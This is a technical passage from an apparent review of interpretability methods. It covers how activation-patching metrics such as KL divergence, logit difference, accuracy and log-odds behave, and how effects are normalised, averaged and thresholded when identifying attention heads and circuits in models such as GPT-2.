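Squaring a small effect can produce a number too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to calculate accurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in PyTorch, the software library that most interpretability researchers use. For years, users had reported negative KL values, which are mathematically impossible, and the usual advice was to replace them with zero. The paper shows that this removes the negative values but leaves many positive ones wrong.

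The errors come from subtracting numbers that are nearly equal. Suppose two answers are equally likely and a patch shifts the logit difference by 0.001. The true KL divergence is $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$, but the standard formula adds a term close to −0.00025 to one close to +0.00025, each about 2,000 times as large in magnitude as the divergence itself. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the two log-probabilities can alone change the result by about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, roughly a quarter of the true value.

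In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the scores used in circuit discovery, scoring edges (connections between components) rather than whole heads. They used the ACDC procedure from a public library to corrupt one edge at a time, restoring it before testing the next. They then compared the library's KL score with a 64-bit calculation from the same logits, and counted the library's score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. For GPT-2 medium, they sampled 29,999 of the 231,877 edges.

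| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Top 1,000 edges recovered, 32-bit | Wrong scores, 16-bit | Top 1,000 edges recovered, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 81% | 96% |
| Later years, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 81% | 38% |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | 2% | 100% | 54% | 96% |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors affected only edges that hardly mattered. They were concentrated in scores below about $10^{-6}$, which for two equally likely answers corresponds to a shift of less than 0.003 logits. Thousands of scores in the GPT-2 settings were negative, but the 1,000 highest-scoring edges stayed the same in every setting. The errors could still affect a search with a very low threshold. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they changed the decision for 84 edges at a threshold of $10^{-6}$ and for none at $10^{-4}$.

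The 16-bit results are more serious, because on GPT-2 medium only 38% of the top 1,000 edges were correct. The proportion of wrong scores is also a poor guide to how badly the ranking is damaged. On the task about later years, only 7% of the scores were wrong, but the list of top edges missed 30% of the edges that belonged on it.

Whole heads should be less vulnerable to rounding error, because patching a head changes all its outgoing connections at once and so tends to have a larger effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is unlikely to determine which heads rank highest in a sweep. In 16-bit arithmetic, the basic rounding error is about $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.06 logits between two equally likely answers. Some heads could easily have real effects that small.

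Yang and colleagues repair the calculation by rewriting the sum as

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t \left( p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t} - p_t + q_t \right)$$

The extra terms sum to zero over the whole vocabulary because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Every term in the new sum is zero or positive, so large positive and negative terms no longer have to cancel. The method also computes $\log(p_t/q_t)$ from the differences between the two runs' logits, because rounding the probabilities loses the information needed. With this repair, none of the 32-bit scores were wrong, and 99.9% of the top 1,000 edges in 16-bit GPT-2 medium were correct.

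The repair can't correct errors that arise while the model runs in 16-bit arithmetic. Even when Yang and colleagues calculated the KL divergence accurately, the edge rankings from 16-bit and 32-bit GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.39. The repair also made little difference to complete ACDC searches in low precision, because each decision affects the later ones. At most 3.3% more edges agreed with the 32-bit circuit. For small models such as GPT-2, it is therefore better to run the whole sweep in 32-bit arithmetic and convert the saved logits to 64-bit before calculating the KL divergence.

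KL divergence can also come out infinite. In theory, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but a computer rounds very small probabilities down to zero. If the clean run gives that token any probability, the formula then divides by zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), which studies why discovered circuits change when prompts are resampled or reworded, reports this problem with Pythia-160M in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Its main results therefore use only logit and probability differences, though the KL experiments that were completed led to similar conclusions. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids the problem, because $z_t - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$ stays finite even when the probability rounds to zero.

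### Accuracy and rank as thresholds

Researchers calculate accuracy, the share of prompts that the model gets right, in two ways. Full-vocabulary accuracy requires the correct token to have the highest logit, while restricted-choice accuracy requires it only to have a higher logit than each token on a list of alternatives. If the correct token is "Mary" and the only alternative is "John", restricted-choice accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive logit difference. GPT-2 small's 99.3% on the IOI task is a restricted-choice accuracy of this kind.

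Accuracy shows how many prompts a patch affects, which an average logit difference can hide. For example, an average of 2 could mean that the model is right by 2 logits on every prompt, or that it is right by 6 on half of them and wrong by 2 on the other half. Restricted-choice accuracy would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Accuracy is a poor measure of individual heads' effects, however, because it changes only when an answer crosses a threshold. Suppose the logit difference is −3.5 in the corrupted run and three heads each add 1.5. Patching any one of them raises it to −2, so the answer is still wrong and accuracy does not change. If a researcher restores the heads one after another, the logit difference rises by 1.5 each time, to −2, −0.5, and then 1, but accuracy changes only when the third head is restored, whichever head that is.

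Averaging accuracy over many prompts makes it look continuous, but each answer still changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. If a patch raises the logit difference by 1.5 on every prompt, it changes the answer only on prompts that started between −1.5 and 0. The head's effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many prompts started in that range.

Rank and top-$k$ accuracy have similar problems. Top-$k$ accuracy counts an answer as correct if it is among the $k$ most likely tokens, so it still has a threshold, only further down the list. Rank changes whenever the answer's logit passes another token's, so its sensitivity depends on how closely the logits are spaced. Thousands of unlikely tokens may have similar logits, and a small increase in the answer's logit can then move it up hundreds of places. Near the top, raising the logit by several units may not change the rank. A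 few prompts with the answer far down the list can therefore dominate an average rank.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how far accuracy and logit difference can diverge. It patched GPT-2 small between IOI sentences that listed the two names in opposite orders, with the aim of making the model choose the repeated name. The first metric is the fractional decrease in logit difference:

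$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{patch}}}{d_{\text{clean}}}$$

A value of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it made the two names equally likely. The second metric, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicted the repeated name. The experiments patched whole layers and single directions within them, not heads.

| What the experiment patched | Average decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
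|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The trained direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference but rarely changed its answer. The paper prefers logit difference because three components with effects of that size would together reliably change the answer.

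The same row also shows that a more sensitive metric doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Patching the whole MLP had a slightly negative effect, and the paper uses this direction as its example of a patch that works through a normally dormant pathway. The low accuracy didn't help detect this problem, because a real component with the same partial effect would also have scored close to zero.

In the last row, the logit difference falls by more than 100% on average, which alone would suggest that the patch usually changes the answer, but accuracy shows that the model switched to the repeated name in fewer than half of the cases. A minority of prompts with very large changes can pull the average above 100%. If interchange accuracy covered the whole vocabulary, a token other than the two names may also have had the highest logit on some prompts.

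### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is appropriate for testing whether a model, or a circuit taken from it, can still do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploratory patching, which looks for contributing heads. They consider discrete metrics, such as accuracy, suitable for confirmatory patching, which replaces everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit still works. Accuracy's threshold is less of a problem there because the test covers the whole circuit and doesn't divide the credit among heads.

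*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses accuracy as a stopping rule. The method repeatedly removes the weakest connections for a task and trains a small set of additional weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. It accepts a cut only if restricted-choice accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and predictions on ordinary text don't get much worse. Performance often stays stable for many rounds and then collapses after a single cut. The method then restores the previous circuit and tries a smaller cut. The rule works for this purpose, but a collapse doesn't show that the last connections removed were solely responsible for the performance.

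A circuit can pass an accuracy test without closely matching the model's output. Senthil Kumar therefore also measures KL divergence from the full model. The median across four tasks and eight models was 0.215. With two equally likely answers, that would correspond to a shift of about 1.4 logits, enough to matter if the aim is to explain the model's confidence as well as its choice.

A circuit and a model can also have equal accuracy but fail on different prompts. If each is right on 90% of prompts, there could be as many as 20% on which only one of them is right. Comparing their answers prompt by prompt shows how often this happens. In 10 of the 11 settings where Senthil Kumar could make the comparison, the condensed circuit predicted the original model's errors better than a circuit of the same size taken from the unmodified model.

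## How should effects be normalised, averaged and cut off?

A sweep of 144 heads over 500 prompts produces 72,000 patching effects, but a paper usually reports a list of perhaps ten heads. To produce this list, a researcher divides the effects by the difference in the metric between the clean and corrupted runs, averages them over the prompts and discards the heads whose average falls below a cut-off. Each step can change the list even when the metric stays the same.

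### What the denominator does

For prompt $i$, let $E_i$ be the patching effect of a head and $G_i = m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}$ the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The normalised effect is $E_i / G_i$.

Dividing every head's average effect by the same positive average gap changes only the units. The heads stay in the same order, and the same heads pass a cut-off of two standard deviations, because the mean and the standard deviation are divided by the same number. Zhang and Nanda normalised logit difference but not probability or KL divergence. With a common denominator, this choice can't have affected which heads each metric detected.

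The gap matters more when comparing experiments. A head that adds 1.4 to the logit difference has a normalised effect of 0.2 when the gap is 7. If a weaker corruption halves the gap to 3.5, the same 1.4 logits give a normalised effect of 0.4, although the head contributes no more than before. Normalised effects from two experiments are therefore hard to compare without knowing the gaps.

A negative normalised effect usually marks a negative head. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), which patches whole layers to study how models process facts, interprets such values as interference. However, the gap itself can be negative if the model favours the clean answer less on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. This flips the sign of every score, so a helpful head gets a negative one. Values above 1 can occur when other components pull in the opposite direction.

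Normalised effects are also not shares of a total, so the percentages for all the heads can add up to more or less than 100%. In the IOI circuit, for example, restoring either the S-inhibition heads or the name movers can recover much of the same difference.

Papers use different sign conventions too. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied how Gemma-2 9B learns from examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" to add one to every sum. The experiments patched activations from ordinary addition into this task, so the normalised scores typically run from 0%, where the patch changes nothing, to −100%, where the model returns to ordinary addition. Head 39.7 scored −27%. In a denoising experiment this would suggest a negative head, but here it means the head strongly supports the "add one" answer.

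### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

There are two ways to normalise over many prompts. A researcher can average the effects and the gaps separately and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average the results:

$$R_{\text{averages}} = \frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i G_i} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{ratios}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{E_i}{G_i}$$

With just two prompts, the results can be far apart:

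| | Gap | Effect of the head | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Second prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Ratio of averages | 4.1 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Average of ratios | | | 62.5% |

The ratio of averages can be rewritten as a weighted average of the same two percentages:

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i G_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}\right) \frac{E_i}{G_i}$$

The ratio of averages weights each prompt by its share of the total gap, so the first prompt has 98% of the weight. The average of ratios weights the two percentages equally, so a shift of one logit counts 40 times as much on the second prompt as on the first. If the head had lowered the logit difference by 0.2 on the second prompt, the ratio of averages would have been 22% and the average of ratios −37.5%. A change of 0.4 logits on a prompt where the corruption hardly mattered would have been enough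 to make the average of ratios negative.

The order of heads can also change. Suppose head A adds 2 logits on the first prompt and nothing on the second, while head B adds nothing on the first and 0.1 on the second. Under the ratio of averages, head A scores 24% and head B scores 1%. Under the average of ratios, head A scores 12.5% and head B scores 25%. Earlier examples showed that averaging can make two metrics rank heads differently, but here both rankings come from the same metric, logit difference.

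A common safeguard is to drop prompts with small gaps. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) averages each head's per-prompt ratios over only the prompts where the gap is at least 0.5. In the example above, this would leave one prompt and a score of 25%. The filter prevents the most extreme scores, but a shift of 0.1 still counts as 20% on a prompt with a gap of 0.5 and as 1.25% on a prompt with a gap of 8. The result also no longer describes prompts on which the corruption had little effect.

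### Extreme scores on single prompts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that averaging before or after dividing can substantially change a circuit's score. They tested the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with averages, then divided the remaining logit difference by the full model's, so that 100% meant the circuit reproduced the model's preference exactly. Wang and colleagues had averaged each logit difference across prompts before dividing, and reported 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the scores were substantially higher.

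Some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which isn't surprising because the score divides by the full model's logit difference. GPT-2 small gets a few IOI sentences wrong, so its logit difference is probably close to zero on some others. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. In a set of 500 prompts, that one sentence would raise the average of ratios by 40 percentage points.

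The scores were also systematically higher for sentence templates in which the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to", than for those in which it came second, as in "Mary and John went to the office. John gave a book to". Even within the middle half of the prompts, scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

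These experiments scored whole circuits, but scores for single heads also divide a change in the output by a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt and can approach zero. A single head usually shifts the logits less than a circuit does, so its scores should be less extreme. But the heads in a sweep also tend to have small average effects, so a few prompts with inflated scores can still determine which heads rank highest.

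Wu and colleagues examined why such extreme scores occur and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their main example was subject–verb agreement, in which GPT-2 small chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They scored each circuit by how far its normalised effect was from 1. Most prompts had low scores, but on one the circuit's error was 20 times the full model's effect. Because they had found a separate circuit for every prompt, they could rule out a shared circuit that suited some prompts better than others as the cause.

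The worst scores came from prompts with the smallest gaps. When Wu and colleagues measured the error without dividing by the gap, it tended to be larger on prompts with larger gaps. The circuits with very poor percentages were therefore not producing outputs that were far off.

A small denominator alone doesn't explain this. If every component's contribution shrank in proportion to the gap, the percentages would stay the same however small the gap became. Wu and colleagues found that contributions shrink unevenly, which they call selective contribution scaling. On prompts where the model responds strongly, the most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor connections contribute only slightly more. For example:

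| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 8 | 0.8 |
| Contribution of the main connections | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Contribution of all other connections | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Share recovered by a circuit of the main connections | 94% | 50% |

The circuit leaves out slightly less on the weak prompt (0.4) than on the other (0.5), but its score is much worse. The same effect could make a head look important on some prompts and marginal on others only because the strength of the model's response varies between prompts.

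For this reason, Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages, which gives little weight to prompts with small gaps. They also point out that searches usually rank connections by average scores. The ratio of averages therefore evaluates the resulting circuit against the same total that the search was meant to explain.

The ratio of averages is the better default for heads too. But Wu and colleagues' explanation applies mainly to extreme scores. It doesn't account for all of the variation that Miller and colleagues reported, because a handful of near-zero gaps can't produce a wide spread in the middle half of the prompts. The ratio of averages also hides poor results on prompts where the model is unsure, so a researcher who cares about those prompts should report their results separately.

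### Relative changes in probability

Dividing by a probability can cause even larger distortions. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied how models do sums, using corrupted prompts with different numbers. If $r$ is the right answer to the clean prompt and $r'$ the right answer to the corrupted one, their metric is

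$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p_{\text{patch}}(r) - p_{\text{corr}}(r)}{p_{\text{corr}}(r)} + \frac{p_{\text{corr}}(r') - p_{\text{patch}}(r')}{p_{\text{patch}}(r')}\right]$$

The first term is the relative rise in the probability of the clean answer, and the second is the fall in the probability of the corrupted answer.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, patching one MLP layer at a time at the last token of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. With token replacement, this metric showed an extremely sharp peak across the layers. They traced the sharpness to the first denominator, the clean answer's probability on the corrupted prompt. That probability is close to zero because the corrupted prompt asks about different numbers. If a patch raises it from 0.1% to 2%, the first term is 19. An equal percentage-point rise from 10% to 11.9% gives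 only 0.19. Gaussian noise left the clean answer with more probability, and the distortion was much smaller.

A little algebra shows how the metric relates to logit difference. Let $\rho = p_{\text{patch}}(r)/p_{\text{corr}}(r)$ and $\rho' = p_{\text{corr}}(r')/p_{\text{patch}}(r')$. The metric is then the average of $\rho - 1$ and $\rho' - 1$. If we average the logarithms of $\rho$ and $\rho'$ instead, we get exactly half the change in logit difference. The two measures nearly agree for small changes, because $\log \rho \approx \rho - 1$ when $\rho$ is close to 1, but they separate quickly as the changes grow:

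| Change in logit difference | Half of that change | Relative-probability metric |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −3 | −0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 3 | 19.1 |

The table assumes that each patch changes the log-probabilities of the two answers by equal and opposite amounts. A patch with three times the effect on logit difference (6 instead of 2) then scores 11 times as high on the relative metric. A plot across layers therefore exaggerates the largest effects. The metric also can't fall below −1, so components with strong negative effects are barely visible next to positive ones.

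On a single prompt, the first term ranks layers as probability does, because its denominator is the same for every layer. Over many prompts, the average mainly reflects those where the clean answer started with the lowest probability. Zhang and Nanda broadly reproduced the original results with this metric, and nothing in their analysis suggests that the layer at the peak is unimportant. However, the metric makes the height of the peak hard to interpret. They tested only MLP layers, but the formula would treat attention heads the same way.

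*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters in words, also reports that normalising a probability-based score gave noisy results when the model was already suppressing the correct answer. The study therefore used logits for all its patching experiments and kept the probability-based score for describing the final output.

### Variation between prompts and templates

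Averaging can hide two kinds of variation. A head's effect may fluctuate from prompt to prompt around a stable value, which more prompts would help estimate. The model may also use different heads for different kinds of prompt, and then the average describes a mixture even if the researcher adds more prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of patching connections in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. When they patched connections exactly, the standard deviation of an effect was often close to half its mean. If the same is true of a head, averaging over 500 independent prompts leaves a standard error of about 2% of the mean. That is enough to distinguish two heads whose effects differ by 10%, but not by 1%. With a fast gradient-based estimate of the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the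 mean, so the same precision would take at least four times as many prompts.

Small differences in effect matter because they can move a component from one side of a cut-off to the other. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and searched for a new circuit each time. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.67 for GPT-2 small on the IOI task but only 0.39 for the larger Llama-3.2-1B. These searches used gradient-based estimates, so a sweep that patches each head exactly should be more stable.

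The way a researcher combines scores can also change the result. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of their search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the Jaccard index with a "median circuit" for each task as a common reference. Two of the configurations differed only in whether they aggregated scores by sum or by median:

| Task | Sum: connections found | Sum: overlap with reference | Median: connections found | Median: overlap with reference |
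|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | 16 | 0.571 | 10 | 0.086 |
| IOI | 7 | 0.182 | 6 | 1.000 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 25 | 1.000 | 21 | 0.840 |

An overlap of 0.086 is very low, partly because the circuits differed in size. The reference for the later-years task had 28 connections, so a circuit of 10 could not have scored above 0.36. A score of 0.086 means the two shared three connections. On the IOI task, the median circuit matched the reference exactly and the sum circuit did not, so neither method was consistently closer to the reference. On both tasks, the sum and median circuits disagreed with the full model's answers equally often, to two decimal places, so testing their answers would not have shown which circuit to prefer.

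Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the later-years task in GPT-2 small by varying several settings at once, and the circuits partly overlapped. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. This suggests that most methods find the same small core of connections, while many borderline connections appear only under some settings.

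Wu and colleagues found the second kind of variation when they identified circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The subject–verb prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 12 percentage points, but the circuit from the first prompt favoured the wrong form by 22.

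A head that restores 20% of the gap in half the templates and nothing in the others averages about 10% when the gaps are similar. A head that restores 10% in every template has the same average but probably a different role. A head that adds 2 logits in one template and removes 2 in another averages zero, so it is left off the list. Averaging absolute effects would reveal it, but random fluctuations would no longer cancel, so every head would appear to have some effect. Showing the signed average for each template avoids both problems.

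### Where to draw the line

Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations compares each head only with the other heads in the sweep. If all the effects were normally distributed noise, about 7 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would still pass. One very large effect can also raise the cut-off enough to exclude a smaller but real one, as an earlier example showed.

The rule works poorly when many heads contribute. Suppose $k$ heads out of 144 have the same positive effect and the others have none. If $f = k/144$, the heads pass only if

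$$1 - f > 2\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

which simplifies to $f < 1/5$. With 28 equally important heads, all 28 pass. With 29, none do. A task spread evenly over many heads would therefore look as if no head mattered.

A fixed cut-off doesn't depend on the other heads, but its level is arbitrary. Ye and colleagues kept heads whose effect on the output was larger than 2% of the gap. Ten heads passed, and the researchers identified six of them as carrying the "add one" rule. They later found that three heads with effects between 1% and 2% also contributed meaningfully. One of the three lowers the logit of the ordinary sum, and another lowers the logit of the number below it. Together, the nine heads reproduced the rule.

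Another option is to keep the $k$ heads with the largest effects. This makes lists easy to compare because they all have the same length, but it selects $k$ heads whether the task depends on three or fifty. The top of a list can be reliable even when the rest isn't. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared exact patching with a gradient-based estimate in Llama-3.1-70B. The top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads and the top-150 lists shared 91%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Most heads probably have effects close to zero, so their order means little.

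The sign of an effect also matters for these lists. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces* keeps the heads with the highest signed averages, which excludes negative heads by design. Wu and colleagues rank connections by absolute value, which mixes negative connections with positive ones. For heads, listing the strongest positive and negative effects separately is clearer.

None of these cut-offs accounts for how much an effect varies between prompts. A significance test does, because it uses that variation to determine whether the average effect could plausibly be zero. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) selects heads by significance and then requires them to restore more than the same number of randomly chosen unselected heads do.

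Testing 144 heads at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives if none had any effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the selected heads. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is no greater than $0.05 \times k/n$. It then selects the first $k$ heads. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* uses the procedure for comparisons across layers, and the same calculation works across heads.

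A sensible rule requires both a minimum effect and enough evidence that the effect isn't zero, because a statistically significant effect can still be small. If a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across 500 prompts, an average of 0.05 logits is significant at the 5% level before any correction. With a gap of 7 logits, that head restores only 0.7% of the gap. With enough prompts, nearly every head that has any effect would pass a significance test.

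Most prompt sets also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Miller and colleagues note that the IOI prompts come from 15 sentence templates. Five hundred prompts can show precisely how a head behaves on those templates, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on new ones.

### What to report

The most useful step is to save the unnormalised effect of every head on every prompt, together with the clean and corrupted scores. For GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, this is a table of 72,000 numbers plus two more per prompt. Anyone with the table can try another way of averaging or another cut-off without running the model again. The paper itself can then give:

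- the average effect in the metric's own units and the average gap, with the ratio of averages as the main normalised score
- the median and quartiles of the per-prompt effects, and the number of prompts that the researcher excluded because of small or negative gaps
- separate averages for each template
- the cut-off, how many heads pass it, and the effects of the heads just below it
- positive and negative heads in separate lists.

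A bootstrap shows how much the list of heads depends on the choice of prompts. The researcher draws 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, recalculates the averages and the cut-off, and repeats this at least 100 times. A head that passes in 98% of the samples is a much safer finding than one that passes in 55%. Drawing whole templates instead of single prompts better shows whether the result would hold for other sentences.

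Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but stress that the field has not yet agreed on a threshold. Two lists of ten heads must share nine to reach 0.8, because sharing eight gives only 0.67. A list that falls short can still be useful if the researcher marks which heads appear in nearly every sample and which are borderline.

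## What can be measured when the behaviour is more than a choice between two words?

In the IOI task, one token is right and another is the obvious wrong answer, so the difference between their logits measures the model's preference between them. Many behaviours don't fit this form. A question may have dozens of right answers, an answer may take several tokens, and a behaviour such as following a formatting instruction may only be visible over a whole response. In these cases, a researcher has to decide what counts as the behaviour before measuring how a patch affects it.

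### Sets of right answers

In the greater-than task, any later year is correct. Zhang and Nanda's logit difference sums the logits of the correct years and subtracts the sum for the incorrect years. This metric is flawed because the two groups usually differ in size, so adding the same amount to every year's logit changes the result.

Let $R$ be the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones. A researcher can avoid this flaw by averaging the logits in each set, by adding up the probabilities of the right answers, or by taking the log-odds between the two sets:

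$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} z_t - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} z_t \qquad\quad P_R = \sum_{t \in R} p_t \qquad\quad \log\frac{P_R}{P_W} = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in W} e^{z_t}$$

A shift shared by all logits changes none of these, but they treat unlikely tokens differently. Suppose the year in the prompt is 1745, "46" has a logit of 4, the other 53 later years and the 45 earlier years have logits of 0, and the model predicts nothing else. Three patches would then have these effects:

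| Effect of the patch | Summed logits | Averaged logits | Log-odds | Probability of a later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "46" by 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 11 points |
| Raises each of the other 53 later years by 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 point |
| Raises every year by 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The token "46" holds about half of the later years' probability, so raising its logit has a large effect on the output. Averaged logits give "46" no more weight than "99". They therefore score the second patch five times as high as the first, although it barely changes what the model would answer. For small changes, the log-odds respond to

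$$\sum_{t \in R} \frac{p_t}{P_R}\,\Delta z_t \;-\; \sum_{t \in W} \frac{p_t}{P_W}\,\Delta z_t$$

which weights each token by its share of its own set's probability.

One advantage of averaged logits is that they correspond to a fixed direction in the residual stream, the average of the right answers' unembedding vectors minus the average of the wrong answers'. A head's output along that direction doesn't depend on which answers are currently likely, so the metric is useful for measuring the head's own output. Log-odds are better for measuring the effect on the model's choice, and they don't flatten near 0% and 100% as the summed probability does.

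Even a yes-or-no question involves sets of tokens, because a model can write "Yes", "yes" or either word with a leading space. Suppose a patch changes the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" from 60% and 20% to 20% and 60%, while "No" stays at 20%. The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" falls from 1.10 to 0, although the model is as likely to agree as before. The log-odds between the set of yes tokens and the set of no tokens stay at 1.39.

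Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used log-odds of this kind to study how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another. For example, the model might answer "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in the other, and measured how much the log-odds of the second answer differed between the two.

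Armstrong looked for the heads responsible by ranking them with a gradient-based estimate and then patching the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, those ten heads reproduced the whole difference or more. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, they reproduced 28% to 40% of it. Ten random heads never reproduced more than 10%.

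These percentages needed a different kind of normalisation. Answering "Yes" to the first question made "Yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others, so the average difference could be close to zero. Dividing by it would have given meaningless results. If $\kappa_i$ is the full difference for pair $i$ and $e_i$ is the part that the patch reproduces, Armstrong's share is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin:

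$$\frac{\sum_i \kappa_i e_i}{\sum_i \kappa_i^2}$$

Pairs with opposite signs no longer cancel, but each pair's percentage is now weighted by the square of its difference. A pair with a difference of 4 counts 16 times as much as a pair with a difference of 1.

### One right answer against everything else

Log-odds are also useful when there is one right answer but no obvious wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements truthfully without using a forbidden word. After "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word could be "California", a wrong answer such as "Florida" or an irrelevant word such as "floor". Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average. The model could replace it with almost anything, so the study compared the right answer $a$ with all other tokens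 together:

$$\log \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a} = z_a - \log \sum_{u \ne a} e^{z_u}$$

The log-odds differ from log-probability only in leaving the answer out of the sum. Raising $z_a$ while the other logits stay fixed therefore raises the log-odds by exactly the same amount. Log-probability rises by less, because its sum includes the answer and so rises too.

The difference is largest when the model is confident. To raise an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9999%, its logit must increase by 9.22. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01, while the log-odds rise by the full 9.22.

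This sensitivity mattered in *Forbidden Facts* because, before patching, the model gave the right answer a probability of more than 50%. The study took each component's output from a run where the prompt forbade the right answer and put it into a run where the prompt forbade another word. The patch changed only what the component added to the final residual stream, so it didn't affect later components. The study then ranked 1,057 components by the average change in log-odds. The top 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs) together suppressed the right answer as strongly as all 1,057.

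The study also preferred log-odds because, as Vaintrob argued, independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. This was only roughly true for Llama-2. The sum of the components' separate effects was close to their joint effect when there were few components, but understated it when there were many.

Like probability, the log-odds of the correct answer against all other tokens can make a head look important when it raises the logits of all states without helping the model choose the right one.

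### Answers of several tokens

The simplest way to score a longer answer is to score only its first token. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) did this when they patched single heads. They subtracted the logit of the strongest competing token in the corrupted run from that of the answer's first token. This works if the first token identifies the answer, but it can't distinguish "New York" from "New Jersey".

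Dura and colleagues also used a single position, although their model wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering. Their prompts led the model to introduce each answer with "The answer is". They took a head's output at each token of the reasoning and patched it into the position just after that phrase in the run without reasoning. Patching heads one at a time produced no meaningful shift towards the reasoning run, so they combined the strongest heads. A score at this position shows which heads carry information that helps the model state the answer, but it could miss heads that mainly help write the reasoning.

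Another option is to score the whole answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* studies models that process images and text, using questions about the values in bar charts. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) feeds the model a fixed answer one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt},\, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

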